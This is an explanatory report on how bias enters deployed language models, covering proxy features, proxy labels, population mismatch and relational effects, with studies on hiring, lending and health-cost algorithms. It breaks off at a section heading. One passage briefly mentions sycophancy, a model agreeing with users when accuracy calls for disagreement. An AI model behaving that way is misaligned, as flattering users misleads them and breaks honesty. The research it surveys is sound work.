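# Sources of bias in deployed language models: proxy variables, population mismatch and relational effects

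## What bias means in a deployed language model and where it can enter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and software that sorts job applications. A model is "deployed" once people outside the laboratory use it for such work. Its answers can differ with the race, sex, age, religion or nationality of the person asking or the person being discussed. Researchers study these differences as bias.

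In its simplest sense, a bias is a systematic difference in a model's output linked to some feature of the input. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair, and it can have several causes. Something in the text may stand in for a characteristic such as race or age. The people represented in the training and test data may differ from the people the model serves. The difference may also depend on the exchange in which the model produces its answer. The cause matters because a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse.

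### From raw text to a working chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it assigns high probability to the words people wrote in a very large body of text. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, points out that nothing in this goal separates the regularities worth learning from the rest. For example, a nurse is a healthcare worker by definition. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which is currently true and harmless to rely on. A nurse is statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion too, but a party guest who assumed that the woman in the dress was the nurse and the man in the suit was not would be behaving badly. All three regularities appear in text as the same kind of pattern, so the model learns all three in pretraining.

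The nurse example shows that pretraining cannot separate acceptable regularities from objectionable ones. It does not show how far later training can correct this, so it does not fully support Resnik's conclusion that harmful bias is unavoidable in any model built this way.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public internet pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as sources of training data. Synthetic data can pass one model's tendencies on to the next. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns geography partly from earlier models' answers and so magnifies their errors and English-speaking slant.

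A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. Much of this training is preference tuning. Paid raters compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers roughly as a rater would. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's parameters to favour answers that score well. This is how the raters' tastes reach the finished product. Anthropic uses crowd workers, engaged through data-work platforms, to select preferred answers, and also notes that its model's output quality varies by language.

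Deployment adds more places where bias can enter. A business that builds on the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user usually cannot see. Some products also have a memory feature, which stores notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into new ones. The model receives all of this, along with the user's own words and documents, as one long input, and any part can shift the result. The position of a detail can also matter. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with demographic information in either the system prompt or the user's message. It reports that the placement changed both how the models described groups and how they allocated resources. Bias was consistently higher when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap between the two placements tended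 to be bigger in larger models.

### Difference and unfairness

Waters and Honenberger define a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard, which requires two things to be treated alike. On this definition, biases are everywhere and many are harmless. If a model's internal representations associate "prostate" more closely with "male" than with "female", no correction is needed. If they associate "doctor" more closely with "male", the asymmetry has the same mathematical form, but Waters and Honenberger call for a correction. They hold that an asymmetry becomes a problem when it misrepresents the world, treats people unfairly or violates an ideal of how decisions should be made.

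Resnik offers a way to put the harmful kind into symbols. Let $P(o \mid r_f)$ be the probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs $o$ when it uses everything in the input. Let $P(o \mid r_n)$ be the probabilities it would give if the input carried no information that it would be wrong to use. The gap between them is

$$D\big(P(o \mid r_f)\,\|\,P(o \mid r_n)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the forbidden information makes no difference and positive otherwise. (Resnik's published formula takes the inverse of this quantity, which would rate a model that ignores the forbidden information as infinitely biased. The divergence without the inverse fits the accompanying description.) The formula leaves two hard jobs undone. Somebody must decide which information is out of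 bounds, and somebody must find a way to take it out of a text that may hint at it in a dozen places.

Lawyers in the United States make a different distinction, based on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or religion that should not drive a decision for legal or ethical reasons. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. A chatbot that marks down an applicant because the application says "female" could be an example. Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. A chatbot that marks down career breaks could have a disparate impact on women even if it never learns an applicant's sex.

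The distinction between facts and values also applies to the tests that researchers use. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call a test descriptive if it has a reasonably objective answer about the world as it is, and normative if the right answer depends on a value that the test's makers should state openly. Many tests are neither. For example, a researcher might ask a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", then count the occupations without deciding whether the completions should match today's labour market or a fairer one. Image search raises the same difficulty, which perfect data would not resolve. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, ask whether the results for "CEO" should reflect that number.

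### When ignoring identity is the fault

A model that disregards group membership altogether will get some questions wrong. Suresh and Guttag note that predictions independent of group can make sense in hiring, where it is illegal to factor in gender or ethnicity, but would be wrong in medicine, where sex can affect what a symptom means. The law also distinguishes between groups in some cases. The compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and an employer who bans headgear may have to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap.

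Most tests would not detect such errors. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of them. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half require distinguishing between two groups, and half require treating them alike. DiffAware is the share of the first half on which the model picks the correct group. CtxtAware falls when the model singles out a group on questions where it should not. They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two established fairness tests but seldom passed 0.75 on the new scores, where guessing yields about 0.33. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware, even on matters of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said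 women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being reminded to be fair.

The pattern persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the normative half of these questions. One set asks whether there should be an effort to raise a group's numbers in a given occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna picked the expected group in 76.8% of the cases where the benchmark calls for one. When the researchers had it answer again, using three follow-ups, one of which just repeated the question, the average fell to 24.8%. When they instead asked first whether group membership was relevant and then for an answer, the figure was 89.7%.

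Zhang and colleagues infer that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They may be right, but splitting the task is a poor remedy. On the occupation questions, GPT-5.6 Luna largely replaced one blanket rule with another. It declared group membership relevant 96.7% of the time, when the correct share was half, and its accuracy over the whole set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. Its accuracy rose on two of the four question sets and fell on the other two. The answer key is also disputable, since a reader who opposes affirmative action would mark the occupation questions differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose tests that reflect their own values.

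Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) generalise the case against blindness in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*. Their example is a chatbot that helps to interpret a child's behaviour before a diagnosis. A child's gender affects how the child shows distress, how teachers and clinicians read it, and how readily they consider ADHD or autism. A system that ignores gender will repeat any under-recognition already built into those readings while looking objective. They therefore propose "bias negotiation", in which a model works out which identities might bear on a case, states which it is relying on and why, asks for missing context, and invites correction.

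Those who argue for taking identity into account acknowledge the danger of stereotyping: a girl's parents do not want an account of girls in general. They argue that models should treat group tendencies as uncertain background, which the person concerned can correct, and that leaving identity out also harms some people. This is persuasive for diagnosis but much less so for scoring job applications, where employers should not use group tendencies. There is little evidence that models can manage this distinction. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several public chatbots and found that they could discuss identity with some care, but also tended to dodge hard trade-offs, apply principles inconsistently and fall back on generic talk of fairness. Such interviews record how a chatbot discusses identity when asked, and Resnik warns that a system's direct answers may not match the biases in its underlying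 representations.

### Several sources, several remedies

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the classic account of the origins of bias in computer systems in 1996, and *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises it in a workshop report. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually older than the system. Technical bias comes from design, as when a voting machine with long written directions leads less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, often after the users or their values have changed. For example, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils from more cooperative cultures. Friedman and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for differences that are both systematic and unfair, a narrower use than the one common in machine learning.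 They add that designers can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when they build or install a system, but can identify emergent bias only once real people use it. This is a problem for a general-purpose chatbot, because people may put it to almost any use.

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) examined the steps of machine learning in more detail and identified seven sources of harm.

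| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflect a world that is itself unjust | Word representations that tie "nurse" to women |
| Representation | The training sample has too few cases from some group | An image collection with 45% of its pictures from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement | A recorded quantity is a poor or uneven stand-in for the real one | Arrests in place of crimes |
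| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Song lyrics mistaken for threats in the posts of Chicago teenagers |
| Learning | A training choice widens gaps in performance | Compact models that lose accuracy on rare cases |
| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the users | Face benchmarks in which dark-skinned women make up 4.4% or 7.4% of images |
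| Deployment | People use the output for something other than its purpose | Scores for the risk of reoffending that help set the length of a sentence |

Their opening example shows why the distinctions matter. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and its performance for women improves. A colleague has a model that uses résumés and people's ratings of them to predict who would make a good laboratory technician. It seldom favours women. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model still seldom favours them.

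The heart-attack model was biased because of its sample, and a larger sample fixed it. The hiring model was biased because it was trained on ratings, which were a proxy for actual suitability. A proxy label is a measurable outcome used as the training target in place of the one that matters. Adding more women's résumés did not fix the problem, because each came with a rating from the same source. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the function that samples the population from the functions that turn real qualities into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes only the sampling, so people who recommend it as a fix are assuming, usually without saying so, that the measurements are sound.

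### One résumé screener, three causes

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a chatbot to score résumés for a laboratory job from 0 to 100, after staff have deleted names and birthplaces. Immigrant applicants score an average of six points lower than native-born applicants who do equally well on a practical test that everyone takes. The gap does not reflect a difference in ability, and the hospital wants to close it.

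The cause could be a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Perhaps the chatbot takes points off any résumé that mentions fluent Tagalog or voluntary work for a Tamil association. The hospital should then stop those details from affecting the score and check whether other details still reveal the applicant's origin. If the model learned the penalty from past managers' ratings, the hospital needs a better target, such as results on the practical test. Adding a thousand more immigrants' résumés rated by the same managers would only teach the model the same penalty.

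The cause could instead be a population mismatch, a difference between the people a model was trained, tuned or tested on and the people it is used by or used on. The training text may contain thousands of pages about American laboratory certificates and hardly any about their Philippine equivalents, so the chatbot gives a valid licence a low or erratic score. In that case, deleting every sign of foreign origin would do harm, because the licence is the applicant's best evidence of being qualified. The hospital should supply the missing information and test the screener on applicants who trained abroad before relying on it.

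The chatbot may also score every résumé fairly when it receives them one at a time. The gap may appear only after a recruiter has complained, earlier in the same conversation, that recent hires from overseas had not settled in, or when the recruiter pastes in ten résumés together and each score comes to depend on the other nine. This is a relational effect, a bias that depends on the exchange or comparison in which an output is produced. An auditor who submitted single résumés would miss it. The remedy is to change the procedure by starting a new conversation for each applicant, leaving out the recruiter's opinions, and shuffling the order of the résumés when a comparison is unavoidable.

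Real cases can mix these causes. The recruiter's complaint can lower an immigrant's score only if something in the résumé still reveals who came from overseas, so a relational effect may work through a proxy. The hospital also can't tell what caused the six-point gap from its size alone, and needs tests that vary one thing at a time to find out.

"Relational effect" is not a settled term. It covers findings from research on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user when accuracy calls for disagreement), on personalisation and memory, on how the order and presence of other options change a judgment, and on how people act on a machine's advice. Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias and Suresh and Guttag's deployment bias come closest, but neither quite fits. Emergent bias also includes changes in the user population, which are a form of population mismatch. Deployment bias begins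 with a gap between a model's purpose and its use, but relational effects can also occur when a model is used as intended, such as when a recruiter pastes ten résumés into a résumé screener.

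## Proxy variables: how one feature stands in for another

The hospital's staff deleted names and birthplaces, but a line about fluent Tagalog still strongly suggests that the applicant comes from the Philippines. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish between proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could recover a protected attribute from a feature, and proxy use, the extent to which the feature actually affects a model's output. Discrimination by proxy requires both. Photographs of faces, for example, have a high proxy capacity for skin colour because a modern image model could predict it from them accurately, but a program trained on those photographs does not necessarily treat people differently by skin colour.

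Investigators can test whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. Whether the feature can stand in for another depends on the data, so they can measure this before anyone builds a model.

### A test for proxy capacity

Lenders in the United States have looked for proxies for decades, because the law bars them from basing credit decisions on race or sex. Their methods are often rough. Many keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, drawn up by a mix of judgment and correlation, and regulators have given them no firm cut-off. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes one. The test flags a feature if, in some region of its values, the share of people who belong to the group is at least $T$:

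$$\max_R P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \ \ge\ T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

Here $X$ is the feature, and $Z=1$ means a person belongs to the group. A region $R$ might be a single postcode or a tenth of the range of incomes. The base rate $\pi$ is the group's share of the people in the data, and $B$ is the strength of evidence the tester requires.

The formula for $T$ is Bayes' rule. Suppose 19% of a group's members fall in some region and only 1% of other people do. Learning that a person is in that region multiplies the odds that they belong to the group by 19, the Bayes factor. If the group makes up half the population, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If the group makes up 3%, the odds rise from 3 to 97 to 57 to 97, a probability of about 0.37. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a fixed cut-off of 95% would require far more evidence for a rare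 group than for a common one, so Sharma sets a different threshold for each group.

| Group's base rate | Threshold $T$ when $B = 19$ | Bayes factor that a fixed 95% cut-off would demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 20% | 83% | 76 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |

Because the threshold for rare groups is low, a region can meet it when only 37% of its people belong to the group. A model that penalised that region would mostly hurt non-members. The test would still be right to flag it, since members would be 19 times as likely as others to be hurt.

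The test looks for the most revealing region because averages can miss it. Correlation measures whether a group's share tends to rise or fall across the whole range of a feature. If members cluster in a narrow band in the middle, the rise on one side of the band cancels the fall on the other. Sharma simulated such a feature for 10,000 people, a fifth of them group members. In the most extreme version, members made up 91% of the most revealing tenth of the range, but the correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. A model that can split people at several values of a feature could easily find that band and treat the people in it differently, and a lender who had checked only the correlation would have no warning of this.

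The same thing happens in real data. Weerts and colleagues examined records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which include each person's relationship to the householder. They measured the link between this column and sex by mutual information, on a scale from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The result was only 0.271, even though 2,328 of the 2,331 people listed as "wife" were women and all but one of the 19,716 listed as "husband" were men. The average is low because the column also contains entries such as "own child" and "not in family", which are much weaker indicators of sex. Sharma's test flags "husband" and "wife" directly.

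The tester still has to choose the size of a region. If each region holds a single person, the highest share is always 100% and the test flags everything, while if one region holds everybody, the share is just the base rate. Small regions can also produce high shares by chance. All 23 people in the census data who were born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample. Sharma therefore recommends comparing $T$ with a conservative lower estimate of the share.

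The test gives lenders a consistent measure, but they also choose $B$, and that choice can decide the result. In census data from California, Sharma found that at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race", against 11.7% of the whole sample. With $B = 3$ the threshold is 28%, so the test flags schooling as a proxy, but with $B = 19$ the threshold would be 72% and schooling would pass easily.

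Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Lenders gain from a test that lets them keep useful variables. The arithmetic is standard and anyone can check it, so the conflict of interest matters more for the choice of $B$ and for Sharma's proposal to adjust proxies instead of removing them. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of a credit history so that it no longer reveals that a borrower is old. In the Californian data, removing schooling made a model slightly worse at predicting income. One type of adjustment kept 51% to 89% of what schooling had contributed, depending on how strongly Sharma set it to hide group membership.

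### Weak cues that combine

The test examines one feature at a time, which is enough to find what Weerts and colleagues call a simple proxy. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute only when combined. They give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once enough women have graduated, having attended the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, and so is being over a certain age, but anyone who attended the school and is over that age must be a man.

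Many weak cues can also add up without any such trick. Suppose a group makes up 13% of applicants, and a résumé contains five cues, each twice as common among members as among others. One cue raises the probability of membership from 13% to 23%, far below the 74% that Sharma's test would require at $B = 19$. If the cues are independent, their Bayes factors multiply:

$$\frac{0.13}{0.87} \times 2^5 \approx 4.78, \qquad \frac{4.78}{1+4.78} \approx 0.83.$$

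The probability is now 83%, although each cue would pass the test on its own. "Independent" here means that within each group, members and non-members, having one of the cues does not make the others more likely.

Real cues are seldom independent. Someone who lists a community association may also list the language its members speak and a festival it runs. If all five cues always appear together, the last four add no information and the probability stays at 23%. If the first cue doubles the odds and each later one multiplies them by only 1.2, the probability is about 38%. In either case, multiplying the separate factors would badly overstate the probability. Dependence can also make cues more informative together, as with the boys' school, where two facts that are nearly useless separately are conclusive when combined.

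Adding up how well each part of a document predicts an attribute does not show how well the whole document predicts it. Weerts and colleagues recommend training a model to predict the attribute from all the features at once and using its accuracy as the measure of the document's predictive capacity. This model should be at least as flexible as the deployed one, or it may miss combinations of features that the deployed model can exploit. A deployed language model can pick up very subtle patterns in wording, so searching for a few suspicious words is not an adequate check.

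### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting a protected attribute from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not stop a model from using other features in its place. For example, the column for sex might be removed from a table of applicants. If sex helped predict the outcome in the training data, any combination of the remaining columns that recovers it will reduce the model's errors. Because training adjusts the model to reduce errors, it will tend to find such combinations without anyone intending it.

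Proxies are harder to remove from text than from a table, because text has no column to delete. "Captain of the women's chess club" shows that an applicant has led a team and that she is probably a woman. If the whole line is deleted, she loses credit for leadership. Deleting only "women's" keeps that credit and removes the most obvious cue to her gender, but the activities, subjects and words in the rest of the application may still reveal it.

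In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how well applicants' gender could be predicted from their applications before and after neutralising gendered words. They converted 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, including essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Given one random woman and one random man, a fairly simple statistical model ranked the woman as more likely to be female 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After language models neutralised names, pronouns, titles, family terms and other gendered words, the figure was still 81.3%.

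In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 language models inferred ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés containing details such as languages and hobbies. Their scores ran from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models inferred ethnicity mostly from languages and gender mainly from leisure and extracurricular activities. Without any of the added details, the score for gender fell to 0.472, about what guessing would give. Human readers did just as well as the models when they saw all the details.

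Hiding the languages on a résumé may not conceal an applicant's ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the languages the same on every résumé, and the models still identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. The study tested nine fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download. All nine identified the group every time from the most obvious cues, but with the faintest cues their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. A test that used only obvious cues would therefore miss these differences. The researchers in both studies chose the cues, so the figures do not measure how much an ordinary résumé reveals.

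Deleting explicit references to a trait sometimes works. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, after anonymisation and a switch to gender-neutral wording. Ethnicity was barely detectable, but gender was still easy to recover from a small set of ordinary words, such as *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker"), which is gender-neutral in German, and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented"). Because language models wrote the résumés, these words may reflect how the models write about men and women more than how German applicants describe themselves.

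These are all measurements of capacity. Researchers have separately tested whether models go on to treat people differently, both with chatbot users and in hiring and lending. Such tests are difficult for the same reason that deletion fails. An investigator can remove the word "women's" and compare the scores, but cannot easily rewrite a cover letter in a man's writing style without changing anything else. Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate how much a text reveals about group membership before it goes into a language model, then rewriting any text that reveals too much, perhaps into a standard dialect. This remains a proposal, and Sharma notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves the meaning.

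### Predictors that differ between groups

Banning every feature with proxy capacity would exclude many useful facts. Average credit scores differ between racial groups in the United States, so a score carries some information about race. Sharma reports that lenders still treat credit scores as acceptable, and suggests using such accepted features as reference points when choosing $B$. This is practical, but it builds existing industry practice into the test.

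A proxy can also be defined by why it predicts the outcome. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* defines a proxy as a variable whose predictive power comes mostly from its correlation with a protected group rather than with a valid credit characteristic. Sharma, an Upstart employee, proposes a different standard, a test that does not use the outcome at all. That test would flag a feature that clearly reveals race even if it were a sound predictor of repayment for reasons unrelated to race, and so not a proxy under Upstart's definition.

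One way to apply the second standard is to test whether a feature still predicts the outcome within a single group. Sex does not vary among women, so a feature that predicted repayment only by revealing sex would not predict it among women. If credit scores separate reliable from unreliable borrowers among Black applicants and among White applicants, they must contain information beyond race.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference between a proxy and a feature that only correlates with a trait, using two examples based on the work of the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. An insurer might predict ill health from membership of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership is predictive because it reveals the genetic mutation that causes the disease, so it is a proxy for the mutation. A hiring program might reward a wide vocabulary because it reflects education.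 If more educated people are less likely to be religious, the program will put believers at a disadvantage, but religion would not be the reason vocabulary is predictive. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, though the employer might still have to justify the disadvantage under disparate impact law.

Using a feature can be unlawful even if it helps a model predict accurately. European Union law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. This includes using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled against basing insurance premiums on sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

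### Proxy labels and the health-cost case

A proxy feature is one of a model's inputs, whereas a proxy label is what the model learns to predict. With a proxy label, "predicting the outcome" means predicting a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. A model can have a bad label even if none of its inputs would fail Sharma's test.

The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment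 and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the extra care would help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Correcting this difference would have raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was unequal access to care, which meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more per year. Their higher average cost can hide this gap and might suggest that the program would favour them.

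Checking the program's predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted costs well for both groups. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias as a relationship between the proxy and the real quantity that differs systematically between groups. A label can be a poor measure without being biased in this sense, for example if it is equally noisy for everyone. The paper also shows that attempts to improve fairness can have the opposite effect. A developer who fits a separate model for each race may predict costs more accurately for both, and so reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

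The remedy is to choose a better label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared possible labels for the same problem, using a measure of how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Black and White patients in the high-risk category differed significantly on this measure when predicted cost defined the category, but not when the predicted number of chronic conditions did. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

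### When more information makes a model worse

A better label is not always available. Police record arrests, for example, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. Developers in this position have often given the model every feature they have, assuming it will ignore the useless ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that using every available feature can make predictions of the real outcome worse.

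Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood has no effect on how much crime people commit. The person who lives there has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same arrest record. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will correctly learn that living in the neighbourhood raises the risk of arrest, but it will be wrong if its predictions are treated as the risk of committing a crime.

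In the simplest case, leaving an extra feature out of a model improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are alike on the features already in the model, the extra feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. Leaving it out also helps if, among those people, it has no correlation with the real outcome.

The equations in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' supplement show how large the damage can be in a simplified world where every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose again that neighbourhood does not affect crime, and that the other links are 0.4, the value the researchers use in their simulation. Adding neighbourhood then reduces the average squared error in predicting arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises the error in predicting crime from 0.98 to 1.14. The larger model therefore predicts crime less accurately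 than using the average for everybody, which would give an error of 1.00.

Extra features still help if the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the features, but developers usually cannot check whether this is the case. The researchers also studied 25,918 felony arrest cases in a large US county, simulating the crimes because nobody had observed them. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others.

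The health data allow a firmer test because they record illness as well as cost. The team trained one model to predict costs from 150 features and another from 128 of them, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model with fewer features found more of these patients at every programme size and selected more Black patients. This is evidence that extra features can do harm, although the released data are synthetic, built to resemble the original records while protecting patients' privacy.

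### Scoring only what is relevant

Models that work from text usually take in more than the relevant features, because an embedding captures a document's style, dialect and much else along with its relevant content. Isley and colleagues used the master's applications in their study to show the effect of training models on such embeddings with biased labels. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the true scores. They then created the biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of $b$ points and lowering women's by the same amount.

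To measure the bias that a model picked up, they switched the gendered cues in each application and compared its scores for the male and female versions. When label bias depends only on gender, as it did here, a model that predicts the biased labels as well as its inputs allow will have

$$\text{gap} = \text{gap with true labels} + 2b \times c,$$

where $c$ is how much the switch changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. The formula ties proxy labels to proxy capacity. If nothing in the inputs reveals gender, $c$ is zero and the model cannot pass on this kind of bias, however large it is. With ordinary embeddings $c$ was 0.91, so nearly all of it came through. An advantage of one point for men and a penalty of one point for women would add about 1.8 points to the gap. At the largest bias tested, with $b$ at 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

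Their remedy is the rubric embedding, which includes only what should count. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on these measures, and a statistical model used only those scores to make its predictions. Gender was hard to predict from the rubric scores. The chance of ranking a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man fell to 61.7%. Switching the gendered cues barely changed the final predictions at any level of label bias. Adding the ordinary embeddings to the rubric scores made predictions of the biased labels more accurate and predictions of the true scores less accurate, consistent with the kitchen-sink result.

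Isley and colleagues also found that a model can show a gender gap even with unbiased labels, which complicates the usual explanation of Amazon's hiring program. That program reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and this is usually attributed to its learning from biased hiring decisions. In the experiment, scores from ordinary embeddings favoured women by about 0.6 points before the researchers added any bias, although the uncertainty was nearly as large. They suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information, such as details of academic performance, and that gender partly stood in for it. If so, the fix is to supply the missing information. The researchers also tried forcing the scores for the male and female versions to match, but this led to a class with fewer women and weaker applicants than the rubric did.

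The results come from one master's programme, and the "true" scores are the judgments of its own admissions officers. A good rubric also takes a lot of expert time and is only as good as its writers' idea of what matters. It cannot correct a label that overvalues something the rubric includes. In another simulation, the researchers biased the labels towards applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still gave the male and female versions of an application the same score, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus for those degrees grew.

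## Whether a chatbot responds to the user's group or to the user's words

People who ask a chatbot what salary to request seldom state their race or age. But they may have just been discussing recipes or an election, and the model receives that whole conversation along with the question. If its answers differ between groups of users, that alone does not show that the model inferred each user's group and adjusted its advice, because that explanation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

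A model can infer a user's group if it names the group correctly when asked. It represents the group if its internal activity carries that information, whether or not anyone asks. It uses the group if it would have answered differently had it taken the user for a member of another group, with everything else the same.

A model could infer a user's ethnicity from a surname and still recommend the same salary to everyone. It could also respond differently to a phrase or subject that is more common in one group, without inferring the user's group. This would create a gap between groups, but telling the model to ignore users' identity would not close it.

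### What a model represents

Researchers often use a probe to look for representations inside a language model. A probe is a simple statistical model that they train to predict something, such as a user's gender, from the numbers inside the language model as it processes a text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and the researchers took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

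Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy could be reached without the chatbot. A classifier that only counted short runs of words and letters in the conversations reached 92% to 98%, and each of the probes' scores fell within the classifier's margin of error. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given trait, so the trait showed in the wording by design. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the first model's style. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Chen and colleagues also took these readings after a prompt that asked the chatbot about the user, so the readings are weak evidence of what the chatbot represents unprompted.

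Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured representation and use separately in three small open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity on sentences typical of experts and of beginners, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for expertise. The further a new prompt's activity lies along this direction, the higher its expertise score. They then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a note that the user was, for example, a woman, Black or on a low income.

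These notes changed the expertise scores. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly at all with race or gender. In a separate hiring task, where names signalled race and gender, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The models therefore seemed to represent differences that their answers mostly did not show.

Those differences could still matter. Artificially pushing Gemma-2-2B's activity towards expertise raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 24.8%. The direction can therefore affect decisions, but the push may have been much larger than anything the word "woman" would cause. It is also unclear whether the score always measures perceived competence, because the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

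A model needs to recognise groups to answer many legitimate questions, so representing a group is not necessarily a fault. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) looks for internal features that researchers could remove to reduce stereotyping while leaving group recognition intact. One difficulty is that models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal units, as *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports. The paper also reports that direct and indirect cues activate the stereotype-related features unevenly.

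### Real conversations before a question

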